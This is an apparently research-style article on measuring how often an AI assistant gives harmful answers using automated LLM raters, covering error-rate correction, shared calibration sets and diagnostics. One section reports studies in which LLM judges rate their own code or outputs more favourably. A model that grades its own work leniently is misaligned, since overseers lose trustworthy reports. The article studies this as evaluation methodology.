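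A newer model can agree less with human labels than an older one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared raters on 200 labelled responses and found that the older GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. Agreement rates alone don't show whether a rater is less capable or applies a different definition of harm. Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it rated safe.

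*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found a different pattern for GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless responses among those a first safety rater was uncertain about. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 26% of them and caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses in that group. People also identified 10 harmful responses that the first rater had confidently passed as safe. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one. The samples are small, and the researchers chose the ten because one rater had already missed them, so these misses are not evidence of low sensitivity overall. The results do suggest that using a stronger rater reduces false flags on borderline responses more readily than it catches the kinds of harmful responses that other raters miss.

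Frontier raters also differ in how often they decline to judge. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which concerns national security and public safety, the best raters had similar F1 scores, about 0.80 to 0.82. But Claude Opus 4.5 returned usable verdicts on only 77% of the material in one configuration, compared with 99.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter refused to judge a disproportionate number of the violations. If a rater skips the worst outputs, the rest have a lower prevalence and a different mix of positives. Error rates that leave out the skipped outputs then describe only part of the target distribution.

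### Agreement among raters

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that agreement among raters did not reliably indicate correctness, so an evaluator without human labels cannot rely on comparing raters to detect bad error rates. On several kinds of harmful request, its four raters were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When three of the raters were all wrong about a response, the fourth's accuracy could be as low as 17%, though it would have stayed near its usual level of a little over 50% if their mistakes had been independent.

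Stronger raters also share mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which concerns research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 91% of nearly 1,000 responses. They agreed with each other on 96% of 20,548 responses. If they had departed from the human labels independently, they would have agreed with each other on at most about 84%. The 91% and 96% figures come from different samples, but that probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. The models agreed with people least on covert prompts, where the human annotators also agreed least with each other, so some of the variation reflects uncertainty about the true label.

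*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same problem in tasks such as grading. In 73 of 84 cases where a specialised model was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Adding raters can reduce random error, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found when they averaged three models' ratings of tone and toxicity, but it does little to correct mistakes the raters share.

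### The size and direction of the changes

The table applies four of these changes to the company's rater to compare their effects. For the last two, it scales the rater's false positive rate by the same proportion as in the original study.

| Observed change | Company's error rates in traffic | Prevalence implied by 620 flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | Se 0.85, Sp 0.96 | 2.7% |
| Average medical test, from the middle prevalence band to the lowest | Se 0.80, Sp 0.974 | 4.6% |
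| HarmBench classifier's loss of sensitivity on stories | Se 0.61, Sp 0.96 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-mini's false positive rate halves | Se 0.85, Sp 0.98 | 5.1% |
| LLaMA Guard's false positive rate rises by half | Se 0.85, Sp 0.94 | 0.3% |

Measured changes in raters' error rates could therefore put the true prevalence anywhere from about a tenth of the company's estimate to nearly twice that estimate. That range is as wide as the sampling interval of 0% to 4.9%. The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would imply something worse, but it applies only to responses that another rater had already flagged.

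The medical evidence gives some reason to expect the corrected prevalence to be too low when the calibration set contains many more positives than the traffic. The studies of automated raters do not support a general rule. The same change of style made three raters more lenient and one stricter, and frontier models with nearly equal accuracy erred in opposite directions. A developer therefore needs human labels from the target distribution to find out which way the error rates have moved, and can't just add a standard margin to one side of the estimate.

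## Comparing two systems with one calibration set

Developers often care less about how often a system fails than about which of two systems fails more. Suppose the company has built a new version of its assistant, B, and all 600 of its calibration labels come from the current version, A. It could pay reviewers to label B's answers too, or correct both raw rates with the rater's error rates measured on A. Ten versions would need 6,000 labels if each had its own calibration set of 600, but only 600 if they shared one.

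Sharing a calibration set assumes the rater has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system's outputs. In a preprint that the job site Indeed released in May 2026, Fiedler studied what happens to a comparison when this assumption is wrong.

### How sharing creates a false difference

Suppose A and B both give harmful answers 5% of the time. The rater catches 85% of the harmful answers from each, but it wrongly flags more of B's harmless answers, perhaps because B writes more bluntly.

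| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Rater's specificity | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Raw rate | 8.05% | 9.95% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 5.0% | 7.3% |

The company would conclude that B is worse by 2.3 percentage points when there is no difference. The extra false alarms add 1.9 points to B's raw rate, and dividing by J increases this to 2.3.

The false difference also looks precise. Both estimates subtract the same false positive rate, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

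θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J.

Uncertainty in the measured specificity, the main source of uncertainty in each separate estimate, also cancels in the difference. With 10,000 rated answers from each version, the difference has a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for A's estimate alone. The difference's 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 3.3 points and excludes the true value of zero.

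The table compares this with other ways to spend 600 labels on the same two versions.

| Use of the 600 labels | Standard error of the difference | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, all labels from A | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |
| PPI++, 300 random answers from each | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Human-only, 300 random answers from each | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 300 labels from each | 2.7 points | 0 |

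Shared calibration has by far the smallest standard error, but its typical error is about 2.4 points when bias is included. That is worse than PPI++ or human labels alone, and only slightly better than Rogan–Gladen with labels from both versions.

### When the order of two systems survives

If the rater's error rates are the same for both systems, the raw difference between them is J times the true difference, so a rater with a positive J puts them in the right order, apart from sampling error. Correcting both systems with the same error rates restores the size of the difference but can't change the order, because it subtracts the same number from each raw rate and divides by the same J. Lee and colleagues could improve on a judge's raw ranking of six chatbots only because they measured the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot.

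If the rater's error rates differ between the two systems, a shared correction can rank them in the wrong order. If B's true failure rate were 4%, B would be safer than A, but the shared correction would estimate its rate at 6.4%. The two would look equally safe only if B's true failure rate were 2.6%, about half of A's.

Some evaluators test a ranking's robustness by adding random errors to the rater's labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did this 1,000 times, at the disagreement rates observed between raters and people, and the model rankings stayed stable, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Random errors that affect all models alike shrink the differences between models without reversing them, so this kind of test is a weak check for errors that favour one model. The paper acknowledges that its results do not rule out systematic bias.

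Collot and colleagues make the same assumption when they advise choosing judges by J. In their 100,000 simulated comparisons of five models, each judge had the same pair of error rates for all five. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, was 75% of the time also the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. They list the assumption as a limitation and recommend calibration sets that contain several models' responses.

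Correcting individual labels tests a ranking more directly. *KnowVis* (2026) had people correct the rater's mistakes on 50 images from five image generators. After the corrections, the second- and third-ranked generators swapped places. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

### Raters that treat their own outputs differently

One reason for unequal error rates is that the rater may have written some of the outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked language models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests to get the true answers. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that it passed for its own code as for an unrelated model's. Some of this may not be favouritism, since a model that misreads a problem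 when writing code may misread it again when checking. Whatever the cause, error rates measured on other models' code would be wrong for correcting GPT-5's ratings of its own code.

Self-preference bias can raise or lower a rater's scores for its own model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) estimated this bias for 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three showed little bias either way. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rater favours related models and adjust for that.

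Reusing a calibration sometimes works. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on one assistant configuration, and the calibration held for three others, including a stronger model. It failed for a fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, and overstated that configuration's quality by 0.31.

### J and ΔJ as warning signs

Fiedler proposes that evaluators measure J separately on each system's outputs before trusting a comparison. A low J means any correction will be unstable. Evaluators can use the difference in J between the two systems, ΔJ, to test whether the systems can share a calibration set. They should not share one if the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing.

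His simulations use two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points. He counts a correct answer as the positive, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts. He held J at 0.3 on the first model and raised ΔJ from 0 to 0.3. At a ΔJ of 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw rates, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. For example, if the first model is right 70% of the time and the second 75%, and the rater's sensitivity equals its specificity on each model, the raw difference is 9 points. The shared correction divides that by the first model's J of 0.3, which gives 30 points.

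PPI++, calibrated on labels from both models, stayed close to nominal coverage throughout. The conditions suited it because the labelled answers came from the same distribution as the target. In a second set of simulations, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while J varied, and the shared correction's intervals missed the true difference too often even when J was moderate.

### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler then tried the estimators on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A rater read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the target set.

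For the shared correction, Qwen served as the established model, which already had labels, and Gemma as the new model, which had none. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the rater.

| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
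| Rogan–Gladen, labels from both | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels from both | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model, but Qwen scored higher on both the raw rates and the shared correction, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction divided the misleading raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made it about two and a half times as large. The problem was clearly visible in ΔJ, which was −0.29 with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

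Measuring the rater's error rates on Gemma 3 separately removed the false conclusion but required twice as many labels. The interval was also too wide to be useful, because the rater's J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09. The second rater, Gemma 4 31B, did little better. It also understated Gemma 3's accuracy, despite being from the same family, and the shared correction gave a difference of −21.8 points.

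In mathematics, the true difference in accuracy between the two models was +0.3 points. The shared correction estimated the difference at −8.9 points with Mistral Large (−15.6 to −3.0) and −5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B (−10.6 to −1.0). Both estimates favoured the wrong model with intervals that excluded zero, although both intervals for ΔJ included zero.

### Why PPI++ overshot in biology

PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction, and its estimate had the correct sign but was about three times the true difference. Doubling the labels barely improved the estimate, which was then +14.2 points.

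The likely cause is an unrepresentative calibration set. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a difference of 12.6 points. On the remaining questions, which define the true accuracy, the difference was only 4.8 points. PPI++ starts from the share of calibration answers labelled correct and gives the rater's verdicts a weight that falls as J falls. For Gemma the weight was about 0.05, so its estimate stayed near the labelled 80.8%. Qwen's weight was nearly 0.5, and the rater accepted a smaller share of its answers in the target set than in the calibration set. PPI++ therefore lowered Qwen's estimate by about 2 points, which widened the difference to about 14 points.

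So the overshoot shows that a weak rater can do little to correct an unlucky sample, not that PPI++ is biased in favour of one model. The second rater gave a similar result, +13.7, but this is not independent confirmation because it relied on the same labelled questions.

### Why PPI++ cannot share labels either

An evaluator might hope to combine the stability of PPI++ with the savings of a shared calibration set. Fiedler proves that this leads back to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With labels from A and a target of B's outputs, the PPI++ formula becomes

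θ_B = h_A + λ(p_B − r_A),

where h_A is the share of A's labelled outputs that are positive and r_A the share that the rater flags. The second term now has to bridge the whole difference in prevalence between the labelled outputs and the target. If the error rates are equal, the two raw rates differ by J times that difference, so λ must be 1/J.

The company's original figures confirm this. A third of its calibration set is harmful, and the rater flags 31% of the whole set and 6.2% of the company's traffic. With λ at 1/0.81, the estimate is 33.3% + 1.235 × (6.2% − 31%), or 2.7%, which matches the Rogan–Gladen result.

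As the rater gets worse, the ordinary PPI++ weight falls towards zero, while 1/J grows without limit. A rater with a low J shrinks the true difference between the systems, so any method that recovers it from raw rates alone has to enlarge it again, which also enlarges the error caused by any mismatch in the error rates. Avoiding this enlarged error requires labels from both systems.

### What ΔJ misses

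Fiedler's appendices add law and engineering, which makes eight comparisons across four subjects and two raters. The shared correction's 95% interval missed the true difference in six of them, the same six in which the raw interval missed it. PPI++ with the same number of labels missed one. The interval for ΔJ excluded zero only for the two biology comparisons, so it gave no warning of the other four failures. (The eight comparisons involve the same two models, so these counts are not a general failure rate.)

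One reason is that ΔJ adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes can cancel even though their effects on the estimate do not. If the company's rater had a sensitivity 0.02 higher on B and a specificity 0.02 lower, ΔJ would be zero, but B's estimate would still be 2.5 points too high. Similarly, in engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma than on Qwen and its sensitivity was 0.06 higher, and the shared correction gave a difference of +20.8 points when the true difference was +1.2.

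Checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have worked better. The interval for the change in specificity excluded zero in that engineering comparison, and the interval for the change in sensitivity excluded zero in mathematics with Mistral Large. Including biology, the separate checks would have flagged four of the six failures.

For rare failures, even this check requires many labels. In the company's example, ΔJ is only 0.02, all of it from specificity. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, reviewers would need to label about 1,900 harmless answers from each version. If they labelled 1,900 random answers from each version instead, the company could estimate the difference from the human labels alone, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and wouldn't need the correction. Sharing a calibration set saves labels mainly when an evaluator has already established that the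 rater's error rates are stable across that family of systems.

### What a comparison should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist. For a comparison of two systems, a report should state:

- whether the figures are raw or corrected, and by which estimator
- which systems' outputs people labelled, how many from each, and the evidence for sharing if the systems share a calibration set
- the rater's sensitivity, specificity and J on each system, and ΔJ, all with intervals
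- the interval for the difference, and which sources of randomness it covers
- whether the interval calculation kept the two systems' answers to the same question together

His other results support reporting the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately as well as ΔJ. They also support reporting each system's own estimate, because the difference between two wrong estimates can be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The raw difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true 2.6, but with J below 0.2, equal error rates would have shrunk the true difference to about half a point. Most of the raw difference came from the rater having different error rates on the two models.

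When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator with the most favourable result. If the company has labels only from A, it can report that the rater's flag rate was 1.9 points higher for B than for A, but that difference alone does not justify calling A the safer version.

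## Checking and repairing the transfer of error rates

The company can't tell from its 620 flags whether error rates measured on an old calibration set still apply. It can find out by labelling current traffic, or use weaker methods that need fewer new labels but more assumptions. The table lists the options from strongest to weakest.

| Procedure | Human labels from the target | What it still assumes |
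|---|---|---|
| Label flagged and unflagged outputs separately | A few hundred per estimate | The human labels are right |
| Test whether the error rates have changed | Thousands, to detect small changes | A change too small to detect does no harm |
| Correct within observable groups | None | Error rates are the same within each group |
| Model how error rates vary across past populations | None, but many earlier calibration sets | The new population resembles the earlier ones |
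| Report bounds | None | The true error rates lie in the chosen ranges |

### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

The most reliable repair is to stop using the old error rates. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged answers and a separate random sample of the unflagged ones, and the company weights the results by the size of each group:

θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × share of unflagged outputs that are positive.

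This is the conditional calibration formula with both probabilities measured on the target, so it doesn't assume transfer. Suppose reviewers label 300 answers from each group and find 112 harmful ones among the flagged answers and 1 among the unflagged. The estimated prevalence is 0.062 × 112/300 + 0.938 × 1/300, or 2.6%. Reviewers should see the two samples mixed together, without the rater's verdicts.

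If a is the precision, b the share of unflagged outputs that are positive, and m_f and m_u the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs that reviewers label, the variance is

Var(θ) = p²·a(1 − a)/m_f + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m_u + (a − b)²·p(1 − p)/n.

At a true prevalence of 2.7%, the standard error is 0.41 points. The same 600 labels would give 0.56 points with PPI++ on a random sample, and 1.22 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction and the existing calibration set. Although 85% of the harmful answers are flagged, a random sample of 600 would include only about 37 flagged answers. Labelling 200 flagged and 400 unflagged answers would lower the standard error further, to 0.38 points.

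The two samples also show how the traffic differs from the calibration set. The table gives the number of harmful answers that reviewers could expect to find for each kind of difference considered earlier. The rater flags 620 answers in every case.

| Calibration set compared with the traffic | True prevalence | Harmful among 300 flagged | Harmful among 300 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 2.7% | 112 | 1.3 |
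| Positives too blatant (Se 0.60) | 3.9% | 114 | 5.0 |
| Positives too subtle (Se 0.95) | 2.4% | 111 | 0.4 |
| Negatives too hard (Sp 0.99) | 6.2% | 255 | 3.0 |
| Negatives too easy (Sp 0.94) | 0.3% | 10 | 0.1 |

Labelling a sample of flagged answers makes a change in specificity easy to detect. The false positive rate in the traffic is p × (1 − precision)/(1 − θ), where p is the share of answers flagged and θ is the prevalence of harmful answers. Labelling 300 flagged answers estimates this rate with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. A random sample of harmless answers would need nearly 7,000 labels to achieve the same standard error. A developer who can label only 50 answers would therefore do better to label flagged ones, because 50 would be enough to distinguish easily between a precision of 37% and one of 85%.

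A change in sensitivity is much harder to detect. It shows up almost entirely in the unflagged sample, where each harmful answer adds 0.31 points to the estimate. The expected number of harmful answers in that sample is 1.3, so reviewers would find none about 27% of the time. Finding none would not show that the rater misses nothing, because an exact 95% interval for the harmful share of unflagged answers would still extend to 1.2%, which could add 1.1 points to the prevalence. If the rater's sensitivity had fallen to 0.60, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.4.

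If the rater gives scores, the company can label more of the unflagged answers that are most likely to be missed failures. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged answers contains four fifths of the missed harmful ones. Splitting the 300 labels for unflagged answers equally between that tenth and the rest would reduce the standard error from 0.41 to about 0.32 points. Landesberg and Narayan give a general method for sampling outputs at unequal rates, which divides the correction from each labelled output by that output's probability of being chosen.

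According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a misclassified proportion requires both error rates, and Tenenbein proposed double sampling to estimate them in a series of papers from 1970. In double sampling, a cheap, fallible method classifies every unit, and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random part of the same sample. Tenenbein also derived the sample sizes that give the most precision for a fixed budget. Sampling the flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates refines this scheme.

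The drawback is that reviewers have to read current outputs for every new estimate. A developer who cannot show user conversations to reviewers, or who needs daily figures, has to use a weaker method.

### Testing whether the error rates have changed

A small labeled sample of the target is rarely enough to detect changes in the rater's error rates that matter. The old calibration set may therefore be unsuitable even if the difference between the old and new error rates is not statistically significant, though many developers would prefer to keep using it in that case.

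For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a change, the number of negatives needed in each set is roughly

7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates. The table applies this to the company's rater, along with the bias that each change would cause at a prevalence of 2.7%.

| Change in specificity | Bias in the corrected estimate | Labelled negatives needed in each set |
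|---|---|---|
| 0.96 to 0.95 | +1.2 points | 6,700 |
| 0.96 to 0.94 | +2.4 points | 1,900 |
| 0.96 to 0.92 | +4.8 points | 550 |

The company has 400 labelled negatives. If it labelled another 400 from current traffic, it would have only a 25% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.96 to 0.94, although that fall would nearly double the estimate. Even an unlimited number of new labels would raise that chance to only slightly above 50%, because the old 400 are too few to establish what specificity used to be.

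Checking sensitivity takes fewer labels because the changes to detect are larger. About 50 harmful answers in each set would be enough to detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.60. But if 3.9% of answers were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 1,300 random answers to find that many.

A failure to detect a change is not evidence that the error rates are the same. To show they are close enough, the company would have to choose the largest bias it could accept, work out how much change in the error rates that allows, and check that the confidence interval for the change stays within that limit. For a bias of one point, specificity may differ by at most 0.83 points. Even if specificity had not changed, showing that the difference is within this limit with 80% power would take about 9,500 labelled negatives in each set. With 9,500 random labels from current traffic, the company could estimate prevalence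 directly with a standard error of 0.17 points.

Landesberg and Narayan make this kind of test a routine part of evaluation. For each new system, they collect roughly 50 to 200 true labels and test whether the average error of their score-based calibration is zero. The evaluator keeps the old calibration if the test passes, and otherwise recalibrates or declines to report an absolute figure for that system.

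The audit found the large failure on the deliberately unhelpful assistant. In a separate experiment on code, it found a smaller error of 0.065 on a 0-to-1 scale when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs. The main experiment used GPT-5's scores as the truth, so it showed that the audit can detect disagreement between two models but did not test whether it can detect disagreement between a model and people.

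The audit is much weaker for rare failures. With 200 random answers, the company could reliably detect only errors of about 2.7 points or more, and 2.7 points is as large as its estimate. The audit also checks only the average, so an overestimate on short answers could cancel out an underestimate on long ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately in ten score bands when this matters, but each band then has a tenth of the labels.

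The company also has a more basic reason not to rely on a pass-or-fail result. Once it has random labels from the target, it can use them in PPI++ to get an estimate that is valid whether or not the old error rates transfer. Using the labels only to approve the old calibration wastes most of their information.

Tests are more useful for monitoring. An ordinary test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses e-values, which measure evidence in a way that allows repeated checking, and combines a few true labels with many predictions. In a simulation that gradually corrupted the labels, this method detected the drift much sooner than a test that used the same true labels alone. Treating the predictions as true labels raised an alarm even earlier, but before the hypothesis being tested had become false. A company could use a monitor like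 this to decide when to pay for a new two-group sample.

### Correcting within groups

With no new labels, a developer can still use the grouped correction described earlier, which adjusts for changes in visible features such as topic, language or generating model. If w_k is group k's share of the target, the estimate is

θ = Σ w_k·(p_k + Sp_k − 1)/(Se_k + Sp_k − 1).

In the earlier example of calibration negatives that were too hard, grouping raised the company's estimate from 2.7% to the true 6.2%. Grouping can also reduce the variance. All the false flags come from the quarter of traffic on dangerous topics, as do 320 of the 400 labelled negatives. The grouped estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 points, compared with 1.2 for the pooled estimate.

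The gain depends on error rates being constant within each group. If near misses in the traffic were slightly easier than those in the calibration set, so that the rater wrongly flagged 3% of them instead of 5%, the true prevalence would be 6.6% instead of 6.2%. If 70% of the harmful answers were subtle, sensitivity on dangerous topics would be 0.60 and the true prevalence would be 9.0%. Sensitivity barely affected the pooled estimate because harmful answers were rare, but about a quarter or more of the answers on dangerous topics are harmful, so an error in sensitivity matters much more there.

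Some groups may also have no labelled positives. In the example, all 200 harmful calibration outputs are on dangerous topics, so the company has no data on the rater's sensitivity for other topics. The grouped correction gives an estimate of zero harm on those topics because the rater flagged nothing. If the rater never flags a certain kind of harm, such as bad tax advice, the corrected estimate will leave all of it out.

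*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators for a related but different problem, covariate shift, where the labelled and target data have different mixes of observable features but an output with given features is equally likely to be positive in both. It argues that earlier PPI methods handle covariate shift only in limited cases.

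The grouped Rogan–Gladen correction requires the rater's error rates within each group to be the same in the calibration set and the traffic. A correction for covariate shift instead requires precision and the share of missed positives among negative verdicts to be the same. On dangerous topics, 38% of the company's calibration outputs are harmful, but only 25% of the traffic is, so reweighting the calibration set by topic and verdict would give an estimate of 7.4% instead of 6.2%. The covariate-shift assumption suits labels from ordinary traffic with a different mix of topics, but not a calibration set for which someone chose the number of harmful examples.

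Finer features don't always help. When Landesberg and Narayan added answer length to their calibration, it ranked 94.4% of system pairs correctly, up from 91.8%, but the typical error in each system's estimated quality rose slightly.

They also tried to reweight one assistant's answers to represent another's, based on how likely each assistant was to produce each answer. For assistants that differed from the original, the weights were so uneven that nearly 5,000 answers carried less information than 50 equally weighted ones. Smoothing made the weights more even, but the method still ranked pairs of systems no better than chance. The original assistant seldom wrote the kinds of answers typical of the others, and reweighting cannot add answers that are missing. A developer moving to a new model is better off labelling some of that model's outputs.

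### Learning from past populations and the Santa Clara survey

A developer with calibration sets from several earlier systems can estimate how much the rater's error rates usually vary between systems and include that variation in the interval. A COVID-19 antibody survey is the best-known example of why including it matters.

In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, they reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%. This implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count, and a fatality rate well below most other estimates. These estimates depended heavily on the test's specificity. In validation samples, 2 of 401 people without antibodies tested positive, a false positive rate of 0.5%, but a rate of 1.5% would account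 for all 50 positives in the survey.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. They first assumed that the test had the same error rates in the survey as in the validation samples, but allowed for sampling error in the estimates of those rates. Their 95% interval for prevalence among the people tested was 0% to 1.8%, so the survey did not provide strong evidence that many people had been infected.

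By the time of this reanalysis, the survey team had already revised its report, using 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. The team pooled the studies as if each error rate were the same in every study, which the data contradicted. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the revised estimate as 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) before demographic weighting and 2.8% after it.

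Gelman and Carpenter instead used a hierarchical model. Each study j has its own specificity, drawn from a distribution that all the studies share:

logit(Sp_j) ~ normal(μ, σ).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, μ is the typical value and σ measures how much studies differ. Sensitivity has a similar distribution. The survey counts as one more study, so its error rates are uncertain even if the averages are estimated precisely.

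With weak assumptions about σ, the interval for prevalence widened to between 0% and 16%. Its upper end was far above the 1.5% who tested positive because three studies were too few to rule out that sensitivity varies enormously and happened to be very low in the survey. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and used a prior that made large differences between studies unlikely, which narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%. The choice of prior hardly affected the middle of the estimate but heavily affected its upper end.

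They argue that every method depends on such a choice, and that pooling the studies amounts to assuming σ is exactly zero. That is a fair reply to the complaint that their result depends on the prior, but it adds no data to support the upper end of the interval. *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) provides code for the analysis.

A developer can apply the same model to an automated rater. Suppose the company had measured specificity on many earlier versions of its assistant and found an average of 0.96, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between versions. Even if the company knew both this average and the sensitivity exactly, the corrected estimate for a new version would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The interval would run from 0% to 6.3%, wider than the original 0% to 4.9%, because the original interval assumed that versions do not differ. The company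 could narrow the interval with labels on the new version, but not with more labels on old ones.

The number of earlier populations matters more than the number of labels in each. If a rater's error rates follow a normal distribution across populations and the company has measured three of them exactly, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the observed one. With 13 populations, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.7 times. Few developers have that many calibration sets for the same rater and definition of harm.

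The model also assumes that nothing sets the new population apart from the old ones. Gelman and Carpenter warn that an experiment with unusual measurement properties needs further information or assumptions. An assistant trained against the rater is a clear example, because past versions without such training are a poor guide to how much the rater's error rates could change.

### Reporting bounds

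If a developer has too few past populations to fit a model, it can choose plausible ranges for sensitivity and specificity and report every prevalence they allow. The corrected estimate rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity, so only two corners of the ranges matter. Suppose the company believes that sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and specificity between 0.95 and 0.98:

- The lowest prevalence is (0.062 − 0.05)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 1.4%.
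- The highest is (0.062 − 0.02)/(0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or 6.2%.

Sampling error in the raw rate widens this to about 0.9% to 6.9%, and no value inside these bounds is a best estimate. The bounds are only as reliable as the ranges used to compute them, so the company should take those ranges from measured changes on similar material, not from the calibration set's confidence intervals, which cover only sampling error.

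An upper bound needs less information. The harmful answers that the rater catches cannot outnumber its flags, so θ·Se is at most p and

θ ≤ p/Se.

If the rater catches at least 70% of harmful answers, prevalence is at most 0.062/0.70, or 8.9%, whatever the rater's specificity. If it catches at least half, the limit is 12.4%. This upper limit is useful when the company is mainly concerned that harm might be more common than the corrected estimate suggests, but it still requires some evidence about how often the rater misses harmful answers.

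Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, applies a more formal version to the Santa Clara data. His method checks every combination of prevalence and error rates and keeps those reasonably compatible with the observed counts, without relying on large-sample approximations. These put prevalence between 0% and 2%, or between 0.7% and 1.5% if the false positive rate was about 0.5%. A survey in New York State, where infection was much more common, gave 13% to 17%, so an imperfect test can still be informative when false positives explain only a small part of the count.

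Toulis's calculation uses the same error rates for the validation samples and the survey, so its bounds account for sampling error in those rates but not for a difference between the two populations. An evaluator worried about transfer has to allow the target's error rates to differ from the calibration set's by a stated amount.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods, including the two-group sample, treat human labels as the truth. If reviewers make mistakes, the estimate measures how often reviewers would call an answer harmful. Suppose they miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly call 1% of harmless ones harmful. If the true prevalence is 2.7%, they would label 3.4% of the traffic harmful, and labelling more answers to the same standard would not correct this error.

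Most of the excess comes from unflagged answers. Among 300 of them, reviewers would probably call about three safe answers harmful, which together add 0.9 points to the estimate. The company can reduce this excess with little extra work by having a second and third reviewer check each of the few unflagged answers that the first called harmful. This would not catch harmful answers that the first reviewer called safe.

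If the reviewers' own error rates are known, the company can correct for them as it would for a rater's. *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections* (Johnson and Kotz, 1986) extends earlier estimates that combine a test method with a standard one. Measuring reviewers' error rates requires a better standard, such as an expert panel, but such a standard may not exist for questions on which experts disagree.

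Latent-class models are designed to work without a reference standard. They treat the true label as unobserved and infer it from how several imperfect raters agree. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences. The results form two four-cell tables, which provide six independent proportions. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the two prevalences and each test's sensitivity and specificity.

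The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, so it cannot be used to check whether those rates transfer. It also assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, one test's mistakes are independent of the other's. Language models that share training data and methods may well break this assumption. In *SciIntBench*, for example, two frontier models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with people.

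If two raters gave identical verdicts on every answer, a latent-class model that assumed independent errors would estimate both raters' error rates as zero. It would then put the company's prevalence at the raw 6.2%, even if most of the flags were false. Raters that share only some of their mistakes would cause a smaller error in the same direction, because the model would still overestimate their accuracy.

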